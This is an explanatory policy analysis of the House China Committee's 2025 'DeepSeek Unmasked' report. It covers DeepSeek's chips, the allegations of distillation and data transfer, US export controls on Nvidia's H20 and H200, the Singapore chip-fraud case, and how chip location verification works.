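# "DeepSeek Unmasked": the House China Committee's 2025 report and its export-control recommendations

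## What the report says and what it recommends

The US House Select Committee on China released "DeepSeek Unmasked", an eleven-page report on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, on 16 April 2025. The committee's chairman, the Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat at the time, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, issued it together. They accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, censoring its answers, copying American AI models and running on restricted chips from the American company Nvidia. They called for wider and more strictly enforced export controls, and for limits on Chinese AI models.

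The House created the Select Committee in January 2023 to investigate competition with the Chinese Communist Party and recommend policy. The committee cannot write export rules or pass laws, so the report's proposals take effect only if Congress legislates or a government agency uses powers it already has. The committee may not last much longer, because some Democrats urged their leaders to close it after the party won the House in November 2026.

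DeepSeek dates from 2023. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by mathematical model. By the committee's account, DeepSeek started with $420 million in funding and shared with High-Flyer a computing cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In January 2025 the company released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers, and let anyone download it. R1 came close to the best American models. DeepSeek said it had trained the model for $5.6 million, Claims Journal (2025) reported, and technology shares fell on the news. (That figure covered one training run of the model underneath R1, not the research or the hardware.)

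American chip controls were meant to make such a result difficult. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export licence, which is government permission to ship an item to a particular country or buyer. Kendler (2024), then in charge of export administration, told the Senate in *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that the bureau was "laser-focused" on challenges from China, including military modernisation. In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for advanced AI chips bound for China if they exceeded two thresholds, one for calculating speed and one for the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia kept selling to China by making chips with slower data exchange, including the H800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test, which brought the H800 under control, and Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20,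 to fit the new limits. BIS began to require a licence for the H20 too in April 2025, the day before the report appeared.

### The four findings

The committee was most certain about user data. DeepSeek stores this data in China, according to its own privacy policy, and Chinese law can compel companies to share it with the state. The committee said the data includes chat histories, device details and typing patterns, and it cited researchers who found much of the traffic poorly encrypted. Its claim about China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company, had weaker support. The security firm Feroot found links to China Mobile in the code of DeepSeek's web login page. The committee conceded that the extent of any transmission "remains unconfirmed", yet in the next paragraph it wrote that DeepSeek "ensures" that Americans' data passes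 through networks under Chinese government control.

The second finding is that DeepSeek shapes its answers to suit Chinese law. The committee wrote that the chatbot "has been reported" to alter or suppress its answers on politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases. It described a filter that deletes answers before the user sees them and a bias built into the model itself. Chinese regulations do require AI output to reflect "core socialist values", so the legal part of this finding holds even if the 85% figure is wrong.

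The committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another, to reproduce the abilities of American models. American companies told the committee they had "high confidence" of this. The committee was more cautious about chips, writing that DeepSeek's model "appears to be powered by" advanced Nvidia chips and "reportedly utilizes" tens of thousands that are "currently restricted" from export to China. "Currently" refers to April 2025, so some of these chips may have been legal when DeepSeek acquired them.

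Several of these qualifications are missing from the report's executive summary and press release. The executive summary refers to "unlawful model distillation techniques", whereas the body describes a violation of American companies' terms of service and quotes OpenAI's terms. Breaking a contract can expose a company to a lawsuit, but it is not automatically a crime, and in this part of the report the committee named no statute that DeepSeek had broken. The press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), goes further. It says that more than 85% of all DeepSeek's responses are manipulated, which would include answers to requests for recipes and computer code. It also says that DeepSeek was "reportedly developed using" over 60,000 Nvidia chips, but the body gives that number as one firm's estimate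 of how many chips DeepSeek has, not how many it used to build a model. The two also differ on dates. The body says Nvidia designed a modified chip to get around the 2022 controls, while the press release places the episode in October 2023.

The committee later repeated its claims with even less qualification. In July 2025 the House Select Committee on China (2025) told the Commerce Department that its report had "detailed" how H20 chips directly enabled R1. The report estimates DeepSeek's H20 stock and proposes restricting the chip, but gives no such account. By January 2026, in a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026), Moolenaar wrote without qualification that DeepSeek steals intellectual property and runs on restricted chips. Other readers of the report also dropped its qualifications. The law firm Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* says the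 House investigation "found" the 85% figure, which the committee had taken from a software company's blog.

Much of the report draws on other people's work. Its account of DeepSeek's ownership uses Chinese corporate filings, which the committee keeps on file and summarises in a chart. Most of the rest relies on press reports and research by security companies. The chip estimate comes from one analyst firm, SemiAnalysis, and the case on distillation comes from a letter by OpenAI and meetings with unnamed executives. The notes cite no intelligence assessment of DeepSeek and no sworn testimony.

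Such material can show who controls the company, what its privacy policy says and what Chinese law requires of it, but not whether the Chinese state has read any American's chats or how a particular chip reached DeepSeek. OpenAI is the best available witness on distillation because it holds the account records that could settle the matter. But it also competes with DeepSeek, the company it accuses, and the committee published only an extract from its letter. The report gives no footnote for its most specific charge, that DeepSeek staff used aliases and bought dozens of accounts through "international banking channels".

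### Recommendation I: chips, enforcement and models

The committee made two recommendations. The first is a list of ten items, three of which concern what the government should control. One item would keep the existing chip controls and extend them to other chips, such as the H20, that perform well in training (building a model) or inference (running the finished model to produce answers). It also covers the machines that make such chips, for which the United States needs help from Japan and the Netherlands. Another item would control remote access, meaning the use of chips in a distant data centre over the internet. Read literally, it covers "all" data centres, computing clusters and models trained with American chips, including most of the world's leading models. The third would have BIS define sensitive AI models by what they can do, such as help create weapons, as well as by how much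 computation went into them.

Five items concern enforcement:

- More money for BIS, whose budget, the committee wrote, had not kept pace with its growing duties.
- A programme, created by Congress, to protect people who report export violations and pay them a share of any resulting penalty.
- Reports to BIS from makers of chips and chipmaking equipment on who ends up using their products. The committee asked the government only to "consider" this one.
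- Closer scrutiny of chip exports to places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, along with joint policing and more prosecutions. Diversion means moving a controlled chip to a forbidden buyer or country after an apparently lawful sale.
- Location verification, a function that lets the seller or the government check roughly where a chip is, as a condition of any licence to ship restricted chips to a country with a high risk of diversion.

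The remaining two items deal with AI models. One would direct a federal agency to write security standards that help American developers protect their models against distillation and theft. The other would bar the federal government from buying Chinese AI models or using them on its devices, though private companies and individuals could still use them. The committee presented this ban as a response to a Chinese strategy of winning market share with cheap, open models.

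Some of the ten recommendations depend on the report's findings more than others. BIS could need more staff even if DeepSeek never used a smuggled chip, and China's content rules are a reason for caution about using Chinese models in government even if the 85% figure is wrong. The case for location verification depends much more on the claim that chip diversion is common.

### Recommendation II: strategic surprise

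The second recommendation is to "prevent and prepare for strategic surprise" from advanced AI. The committee feared that a rival's AI might be decisive before a conflict had begun, and it described the government's current efforts as piecemeal. It asked for better coordination between agencies on tasks such as testing the most advanced models for safety and security. It also made four requests of the national security agencies.

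The report says the agencies should monitor China's progress toward highly advanced AI, "such as artificial general intelligence", by identifying the researchers, data centres, energy projects and smuggling networks that matter most to it. The committee did not define artificial general intelligence (AGI), which commonly means AI that matches human experts across most kinds of intellectual work. Military planners should include AI in their planning for competition with China, including through war games. The agencies should also draw up contingency plans for crises that the AI competition might cause. The fourth request was to replace the career director of the Defense Technology Security Administration with a Senate-confirmed official equal in rank to an under secretary. This Pentagon office handles the transfer of sensitive technology abroad and reviews export licences for the department.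 The committee wanted security arguments to carry more weight when agencies disagree about exports.

The report opens with a remark from an unnamed American AI executive, who said that some in the industry claim an 18-month lead over China but "it's closer to three months". The committee gave no method for either number. A lead can mean the delay before a Chinese model matches an American test score, or a gap in chips or unreleased research, and these can differ. A reader who favours export controls can take a three-month lead as a reason to tighten them, while a sceptic can take it as evidence that two and a half years of controls had achieved very little. The committee wrote that China could still innovate rapidly "despite U.S. efforts to stop them", and took the short lead as a reason to tighten controls.

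Congress has enacted something close to part of this recommendation. Section 1535 of the annual defence law, in force since 18 December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), this group of senior officials must assess adversaries' use of AI, "including any pursuit or development" of AGI, and develop options for defending against it. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, the unclassified part will be public, and its mandate ends in December 2027. The section requires forecasts, but not war games or continuous monitoring of particular Chinese laboratories and data centres.

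It is hard to say how much the section owes to the Select Committee. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8*, offered in 2025 by the committee's chairman, Moolenaar, proposed a Pentagon initiative to study advanced AI and China's pursuit of it, but the resemblance does not prove that the section came from it.

A later proposal is closer to what the committee asked for. In June 2026, Representative Harrigan of North Carolina proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" for the next defence bill, with war games, response plans and a permanent team to track Chinese progress (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, Harrigan, 2026). The bill was still unfinished in the autumn. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares a version that the full House had passed with one that had only cleared committee in the Senate.

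The request about the technology security office has fared worse. The committee wanted the head of the office to rank with an under secretary. In February 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, instead placed both the office and the agency that manages arms sales under the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, whose job includes promoting exports. The announcement promised earlier attention to technology security but focused mainly on delivering American weapons to allies faster.

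### The letter to Nvidia and the early reception

Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi also wrote to Nvidia on the day of the report. Claims Journal reported that they asked the company to identify the customers in 11 Asian countries who had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, as well as the chips' end users, singling out Malaysia and Singapore. They also requested Nvidia's communications with DeepSeek and, Mintz noted, any contracts with Chinese entities under US restrictions. Nvidia had until 30 April to respond.

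Nvidia replied publicly that it follows the government's directions on exports "to the letter" and that products sold through Singapore go to other places, "including the United States and Taiwan, not to China". This addresses the suspicion about Nvidia's own shipments, but not what buyers do with the chips after delivery, which is when diversion would happen.

According to Moolenaar's January 2026 letter, the documents Nvidia handed over showed its engineers helping DeepSeek train more efficiently on H800 chips. They also showed that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as an ordinary commercial partner, and Moolenaar acknowledged that DeepSeek "was not on any U.S. blacklist" at the time. The letter does not say that the documents revealed any smuggled chips. Moolenaar argues instead that no seller can tell a civilian Chinese customer from a military one, which is a different complaint from the one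 that prompted the request for documents.

Some early readers wanted the government to go further. *Probing DeepSeek’s Success, House Select Committee on China Opens Investigation into Nvidia* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, urged the Pentagon to review whether DeepSeek belongs on its list of Chinese military companies and called for more spending on research and data centres in the United States.

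Huot-Marchand (2025), in *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*, took a more critical view, quoting the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich's objection that American AI companies also collect users' data without explaining what they do with it. The committee's best reply is that Chinese law gives the state a claim on DeepSeek's data, but that doesn't help users whose data an American company misuses. Huot-Marchand also contrasted the report with a warning from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington institute, that policymakers should not attribute DeepSeek's success to theft and propaganda, since the company had made real technical breakthroughs.

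The institute published that warning in March, before the report came out, but it still applies to the report. Apart from the line about rapid innovation, the committee said almost nothing about how DeepSeek got so much from its hardware. It cited a paper by DeepSeek's engineers on building a cheaper computing cluster, but only as evidence of the company's ties to High-Flyer.

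## How DeepSeek got its chips, and whether to restrict the H20

An export control applies only to shipments made after it takes effect, so a Chinese company that bought a chip earlier broke no rule and can keep using it. The chips that the committee calls "currently restricted" may therefore include some that DeepSeek bought before any control existed, some that Nvidia designed to stay under the limits in force at the time, and some that already needed a licence for China when DeepSeek acquired them. Only the last group gives reason to suspect that somebody broke the law.

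The committee listed 60,000 chips of four kinds:

| Chip | Committee's figure | Licence needed for China since | Lawful route to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 2022 | High-Flyer bought 10,000 in 2021 |
| H800 | 10,000 | October 2023 | Nvidia sold it freely in China until the 2023 rule |
| H20 | 30,000 | April 2025 | Nvidia sold it freely in China until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 2022 | A licence, or use outside China |

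The H100 is the only one of the four chip models that Nvidia never sold freely in China, and H100s make up a sixth of the total.

That fraction is no more reliable than the estimate behind it, which comes from Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) in *DeepSeek Debates*, an article by the analyst firm SemiAnalysis. They believed that DeepSeek had access to "around 50,000 Hopper GPUs", the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. About 10,000 were H800s and another 10,000 were H100s, which leaves about 30,000 H20s. DeepSeek had also ordered many more H20s, and any order still open in April 2025 would have needed a licence. High-Flyer shares the chips and uses some of them for trading.

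Patel and colleagues gave no purchase dates or sellers for the Hopper chips. The share of barred chips is higher than a sixth if DeepSeek bought some of its H800s after October 2023, and may be lower if some of the H100s are in data centres outside China. An unnamed American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s despite the controls, and Nvidia answered that its own review pointed to lawfully acquired H800s. Neither published the evidence. Chip smuggling into China as a whole is much better documented. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up there, but that total does not show whether any went to DeepSeek.

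### What the published training run needed

DeepSeek published figures for V3, the model R1 was built on. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour) on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Spread across all the chips, that is about 1,361 hours, or 57 days. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the cost is about $5.6 million, which is the widely quoted figure.

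An H800 calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, a limit that DeepSeek's engineers worked around. The run therefore needed no H100s. For two months, it used about a fifth of the H800s in the SemiAnalysis estimate.

The figure excludes most of the cost of building such a model. Patel and colleagues were confident that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent well over $500 million on hardware, citing the cost of testing ideas that might not work. One of DeepSeek's main innovations, a way to reduce the memory a model needs to keep track of a conversation, took a team several months. The V3 figure also excludes the later training that turned V3 into R1. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had kept quiet about that stage because the number would reveal a larger stock of chips. DeepSeek later reported in *Nature* that this training used 512 H800s and cost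 $294,000. That figure also covers only particular runs, so DeepSeek could still have used H100s for earlier experiments or to serve users. It also doesn't include the value of any outputs that DeepSeek copied from American models.

Nvidia's internal documents add less information than the committee suggested. Moolenaar argued in the Select Committee's January 2026 letter to the Commerce Department that Nvidia's engineers had enabled DeepSeek to reach "frontier" performance on H800s. The letter quotes Nvidia records that attribute the gains to "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and repeat the figure of 2.788 million GPU hours. Both the phrase and the figure also appear in DeepSeek's public paper on V3, where the company's engineers describe their own work. The records may well show substantial help from Nvidia, but these quotations do not establish how much of the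 efficiency came from that help.

Moolenaar also reported that Nvidia had proposed offering DeepSeek's model as a packaged product for business customers and had used R1 to write code for its own chips. Both would have followed the model's release, so they could not have helped DeepSeek build it. Nvidia responded that the Chinese military has plenty of domestic chips and that it would make no sense for the military to depend on American technology. That response addresses the charge of helping the military, but not the charge about technical support. If anything, the documents favour DeepSeek's account of V3, since they describe a model trained on H800s.

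### Why the H20 passed the 2023 rule

The October 2023 rule measures a chip by its "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions. The factor of two counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the precision of the numbers, and including it stops a manufacturer from gaining an advantage by quoting speeds at a different precision.

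Nvidia lists the H20 at 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 148 × 16 = 2,368. The H100 performs about 989 trillion, for a TPP of roughly 15,800. A chip needs a licence for export to China if its TPP is at least 4,800, and a lower tier of the rule starts at 2,400, 32 points above the H20. The rule also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they have at least 3.2 points per square millimetre. The H20 is a large chip and has about 2.9.

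None of these tests measures memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory. The H20 reads 4 terabytes per second against 3.35 for the H100, and it holds more data (96 gigabytes against 80). Bandwidth matters for inference because a language model generates its answer one token (a short piece of text) at a time, and the chip must read the model's active parameters from memory again for each token. If each token requires reading 40 gigabytes, the H20 can produce at most 100 tokens per second and the H100 about 84, however fast either can calculate.

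The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them and calculation becomes the bottleneck. Processing a long prompt also depends mostly on calculation. Still, Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had run its models more efficiently on H20s because of their memory.

The 30,000 H20s the committee cites equal about 4,500 H100s by TPP, but about 36,000 by memory bandwidth. Under a rule based only on TPP, they count as a minor purchase. Reasoning models make memory bandwidth more important, because they write at length before answering and their training involves generating and grading large amounts of such text.

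### From the H20 to the H200

BIS closed this gap in April 2025 by writing to Nvidia rather than changing the general rule. According to Nvidia, the new licence requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or speed of data exchange. BIS had therefore, in effect, already met the committee's best-known request on chips when the report came out. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in H20 inventory and commitments that quarter.

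The restriction lasted about three months in practice. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration assured Nvidia in the summer that it could resume H20 shipments. The chip still needed a licence, but the government was now willing to grant one, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and sales stayed small.

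In December 2025 President Trump went further and approved sales of the H200, a newer chip with the H100's calculating speed and more memory. A January 2026 BIS rule put this into effect by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20, whose sales the same administration had stopped nine months before the rule. Exporters must certify that the chips will not serve military users. Moolenaar wanted BIS to enforce that condition strictly, even if that ended H200 exports to China.

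The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) put licence requests at 3.4 million chips and approvals at more than 879,000. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the period as December 2025 to May 2026. It also lists approvals for four companies that the Pentagon counts as linked to the Chinese military: 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These make up 31% of all approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former American official, called it astonishing that such companies had received over 30% of the chips "sent to China", but the data cover approvals, not deliveries.

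Far fewer chips were delivered than were approved. A Commerce Department official told Congress in July that "very few" had been delivered, and several large Chinese internet companies later obtained about 10,000 H200s each. One reason was that Beijing had its own controls. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that buyers had to keep most of their American-approved allowance outside mainland China. Nvidia then stopped shipping to China in November. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that the company had sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips to China in the latest quarter. Nvidia left China's data centres out of its next forecast. At an illustrative $30,000 per chip, those sales come to 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved.

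In early December 2026, Chinese buyers could still get an American licence for an H20 or H200, but Nvidia was not filling H200 orders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

Congress was moving the other way. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had put the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) records. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed it and two other chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose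 approval the package needed. The act would stop sales to China of chips in the class of Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. (The other two measures concern chip tracking and chipmaking machines.)

Scott told a hearing that day that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The act, as Faisal describes it, is narrower. It would leave the H20 and H200 subject to licensing, with Congress able to object, so it would not guarantee the restriction the committee wanted in 2025.

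### The argument over selling to China

Supporters of export controls argue that a shortage of chips holds Chinese AI back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. Critics reply that DeepSeek matched American models anyway, and that scarcity pushed it to become more efficient. Its memory-saving technique cut the data stored for each conversation by about 93%.

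Even with more efficient methods, a laboratory can do more with more chips. Patel and colleagues expected American laboratories to copy DeepSeek's published improvements almost immediately. They also attributed the size of DeepSeek's cluster to the "lag in export controls". On that view, DeepSeek's success is weak evidence of what a full embargo would do, because the company bought much of its hardware before the controls covered it.

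Nvidia's main objection is that a ban helps Huawei, the Chinese company that makes the Ascend line of AI chips. Chinese firms that cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei and adapt their software to its chips, and Huawei can use the revenue to design better ones. Supporters of the controls answer that Huawei is limited by how many chips it can make, not by demand. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. By SemiAnalysis's count, Nvidia had made more than a million chips for the Chinese market in the nine months before February 2025.

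Huawei's Ascend 910C calculates about five times as fast as an H20, so 200,000 of them would roughly equal a million H20s in raw computing power, but with about a sixth of the combined memory bandwidth. This suggests that H20 sales were most valuable to China for inference, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth and is where Huawei's chips could least easily replace H20s.

Evidence from 2026 partly supports both sides. James reported in August that Chinese-made chips had already taken over the home market and that the H200 had arrived too late for Nvidia, as the company had warned. But exporters applied to send 3.4 million American chips to China, which suggests large unmet demand even if they padded their applications. Beijing also held back chips that Washington had approved, so it is hard to blame Huawei's gains on American controls alone. If Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy domestic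 chips, it can favour Huawei whatever BIS does.

Patel and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had done very little with Huawei's chips. Later that year the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on them, run into technical trouble and gone back to Nvidia for training while using Huawei for inference. By 2026 Huawei's chips were handling part of DeepSeek's inference. They have become a real substitute for the H20 in inference, the work it does best. This weakens the case for restricting the H20 today more than it weakens the case the committee made in 2025.

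Moolenaar's January 2026 letter also raises military use. It cites procurement records gathered by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, as evidence that Chinese forces are adopting DeepSeek's models. The reported uses include military hospitals and mobilisation planning. If a civilian company's work can reach the army this easily, a promise that its chips will have no military use gives little assurance. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that "we don't have to worry" about military use, because China's forces could not rely on a supply that Washington might cut off. That is a plausible reason for an army to avoid building its own systems around Nvidia chips, but it does not apply to a finished model, which anyone can download and which keeps working after the supply of chips ends.

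Critics also argue that chip restrictions would harm American industry. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, urged lawmakers to leave the chip measures out of the defence bill for this reason. Nvidia's immediate loss is now small. In November it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double the figure a year earlier, of which $2.4 billion, or about 2%, came from China. The larger worry is that developers outside the United States may eventually write their software for Huawei's chips, and revenue figures cannot show whether they will.

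### Machines that make chips

If Huawei's production is the limit, controls on its suppliers may matter most. American rules keep Huawei from using the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, so it depends largely on SMIC, a Chinese company that makes chips with older foreign machines. Those machines need spare parts and regular servicing. The committee's proposal for wider equipment controls covers such machines.

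The MATCH Act, one of the measures that Scott approved for the defence bill, would carry out much of this. According to Faisal, it would restrict sales and servicing of equipment from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. An earlier version would have banned companies from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened it to require American permission instead.

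A deadline set in Washington is a less friendly way to get the "enhanced cooperation" the committee spoke of. ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, so the Dutch have far more to lose, relative to ASML's size, than the United States does from Nvidia's lost sales. China objected too, protesting in July against the plan to attach the three measures to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

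### Defining a model by what it can do

The committee also wanted BIS to stop relying on computing operations alone to identify AI models that matter for national security. When the report appeared, BIS had a rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, that controlled the export of the parameters of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

DeepSeek shows why such a number can mislead. A common estimate of the operations used in training is six times the number of parameters the model uses at each step, multiplied by the number of pieces of text it trains on. For V3 that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. The rule would not have covered V3 anyway, since it was a Chinese model that DeepSeek had published. A fixed threshold also goes out of date. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that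 the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of four each year, so after two years a developer could match a model at the threshold with a sixteenth of the operations.

A definition based on capability, such as the committee's example of a model "capable of assisting in the creation of weapons", avoids this but is harder to apply. A chemistry textbook can assist in the creation of weapons, so BIS would have to say how much help counts and which tests measure it. Test results also vary with the tools and instructions that testers give the model. And a developer can count operations before training begins, but can't test for dangerous abilities until a model exists. A workable rule might require testing for models trained with more than a set amount of computation, then use the results to decide which ones need a licence. This would still miss a small, efficient model like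 V3 unless the computation threshold were low.

In May 2025, less than a month after the report, BIS instead announced that it would rescind the Biden rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The announcement included no capability test to replace the count of operations. The three measures bound for the defence bill, as Faisal describes them, regulate chips, access to chips and chipmaking machines, but not models.

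## Tracking chips, policing sales and limiting remote access

Export controls have little effect if a buyer in a third country can pass a restricted chip on to China. The committee suspected that this was happening through Singapore, and its main evidence was a chart of Nvidia's revenue. In January 2022, China accounted for 25% of that revenue and Singapore for less than 5%. After the controls began, Singapore's share overtook China's. Yet shipments to Singapore make up less than 2% of Nvidia's revenue, and the committee asked whether Chinese customers were diverting the rest.

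The two Singapore figures measure different things. Nvidia sorts its revenue by billing address, and Singapore accounted for 18% of it in the year to January 2025. Nvidia says in its annual filing that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoices, while the products almost always go elsewhere. For example, a cloud company might pay from an office in Singapore for chips that end up in a data centre in Texas. Those chips would count toward the 18% but not the 2%, and the same would be true of chips that went on to China. The gap between the figures shows how much Nvidia billed in Singapore and shipped elsewhere, but not where those products went.

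Smuggled chips may not appear in that gap. Nvidia sells many of its chips to companies such as Dell and Super Micro, which build them into servers. If a Singapore firm buys the servers and sends them on, Nvidia's accounts record only the sale to the server maker.

### The Singapore prosecution

The committee also wrote that Singapore had charged three people over "the illegal export of advanced Nvidia chips to DeepSeek in China". It cited a Reuters story with a more cautious headline, which described the charge as fraud and attributed the connection with Nvidia chips to media reports.

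The charges match the Reuters headline. Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, reports that prosecutors accuse executives of the Aperia Group, a set of Singapore technology companies, of lying to Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025. The executives allegedly said that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. A preliminary police investigation found that Dell and Super Micro servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips, had gone to Singapore and then to Malaysia. The charges are for fraud and, since July 2026, money laundering, not for exports to DeepSeek.

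Prosecutors have since expanded the case, charging a fourth executive in April 2026 and four companies in July, when police also acted to secure a house and bank funds worth about 56 million Singapore dollars. In November they brought 41 charges against a fifth person over 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). AsiaOne describes the counts as consenting to fraud, while CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) describes them as consenting to money laundering. The servers would contain about 7,300 chips in total if each held eight, a common design. Convictions would establish that the defendants lied to their suppliers, but not necessarily that the chips reached China, let alone DeepSeek.

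The committee was right that diversion is a problem, although its revenue chart could not show it. There is better evidence for diversion in general. American prosecutors have charged people with shipping Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but Faisal reports that on 3 December 2026 he acknowledged to senators that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China.

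### Money, informers and paperwork

The report's first enforcement recommendation was funding for BIS. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, counted one BIS export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia in 2024. Congress has since raised the bureau's annual budget by 23%, from $191 million to $235 million. More officers can inspect more sites and read more licence applications, but they still need to know which sites to inspect.

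Informers can help with that, because a shipping clerk or a data-centre technician may notice things that no official would. The Singapore investigation began with an anonymous tip. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would protect informers from retaliation and pay them 10% to 30% of the resulting fine. BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of a sale, so a tip about a $50 million sale could earn between $10 million and $30 million. But the government must collect the fine before it pays a reward, and a shell company abroad may have nothing to seize. Rewards therefore work best against established firms with assets in the United States. The bill is not among the three chip measures bound for the defence bill.

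End-user reports can be unreliable because the seller often depends on the buyer's word. In the Singapore case, the suppliers had a statement about the end user that prosecutors say was false, and a report to BIS would have repeated it. The report could still be useful, because an inspector who visited the named site and found no servers would have evidence that the statement was false.

Part of this proposal is now in force, along with closer scrutiny of high-risk countries. Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), qualifying customers with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt, but the exporter must report those sales. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block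 China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China and certain other countries must also identify their end users.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification relies less on the buyer's word. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a maximum distance:

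distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore receives the reply after 8 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip is at most 200 × 8 ÷ 2 = 800 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because the round trip over fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in empty space, the chip could be at most 1,200 kilometres away.

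A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so the chip can seem farther from the server than it is, but not closer. A slow reply does not prove smuggling, since a congested network has the same effect. The check also needs servers near the permitted location. A server in California is so far from Malaysia that the reply time of a chip in Malaysia would not rule out its being in China. The method depends on the chip's key staying secret, because anyone who extracted it could use another device near the server to answer for a chip that had gone elsewhere.

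The simplest way to evade the check is to disconnect the chip. Some lawful owners also keep their computers off the internet for security, so officials would have to find out why a chip wasn't responding. Tracking would therefore add to BIS's work as well as help with it. As an illustration, if the scheme covered a million chips and one in a thousand failed to respond each month, BIS would have 1,000 cases a month to follow up.

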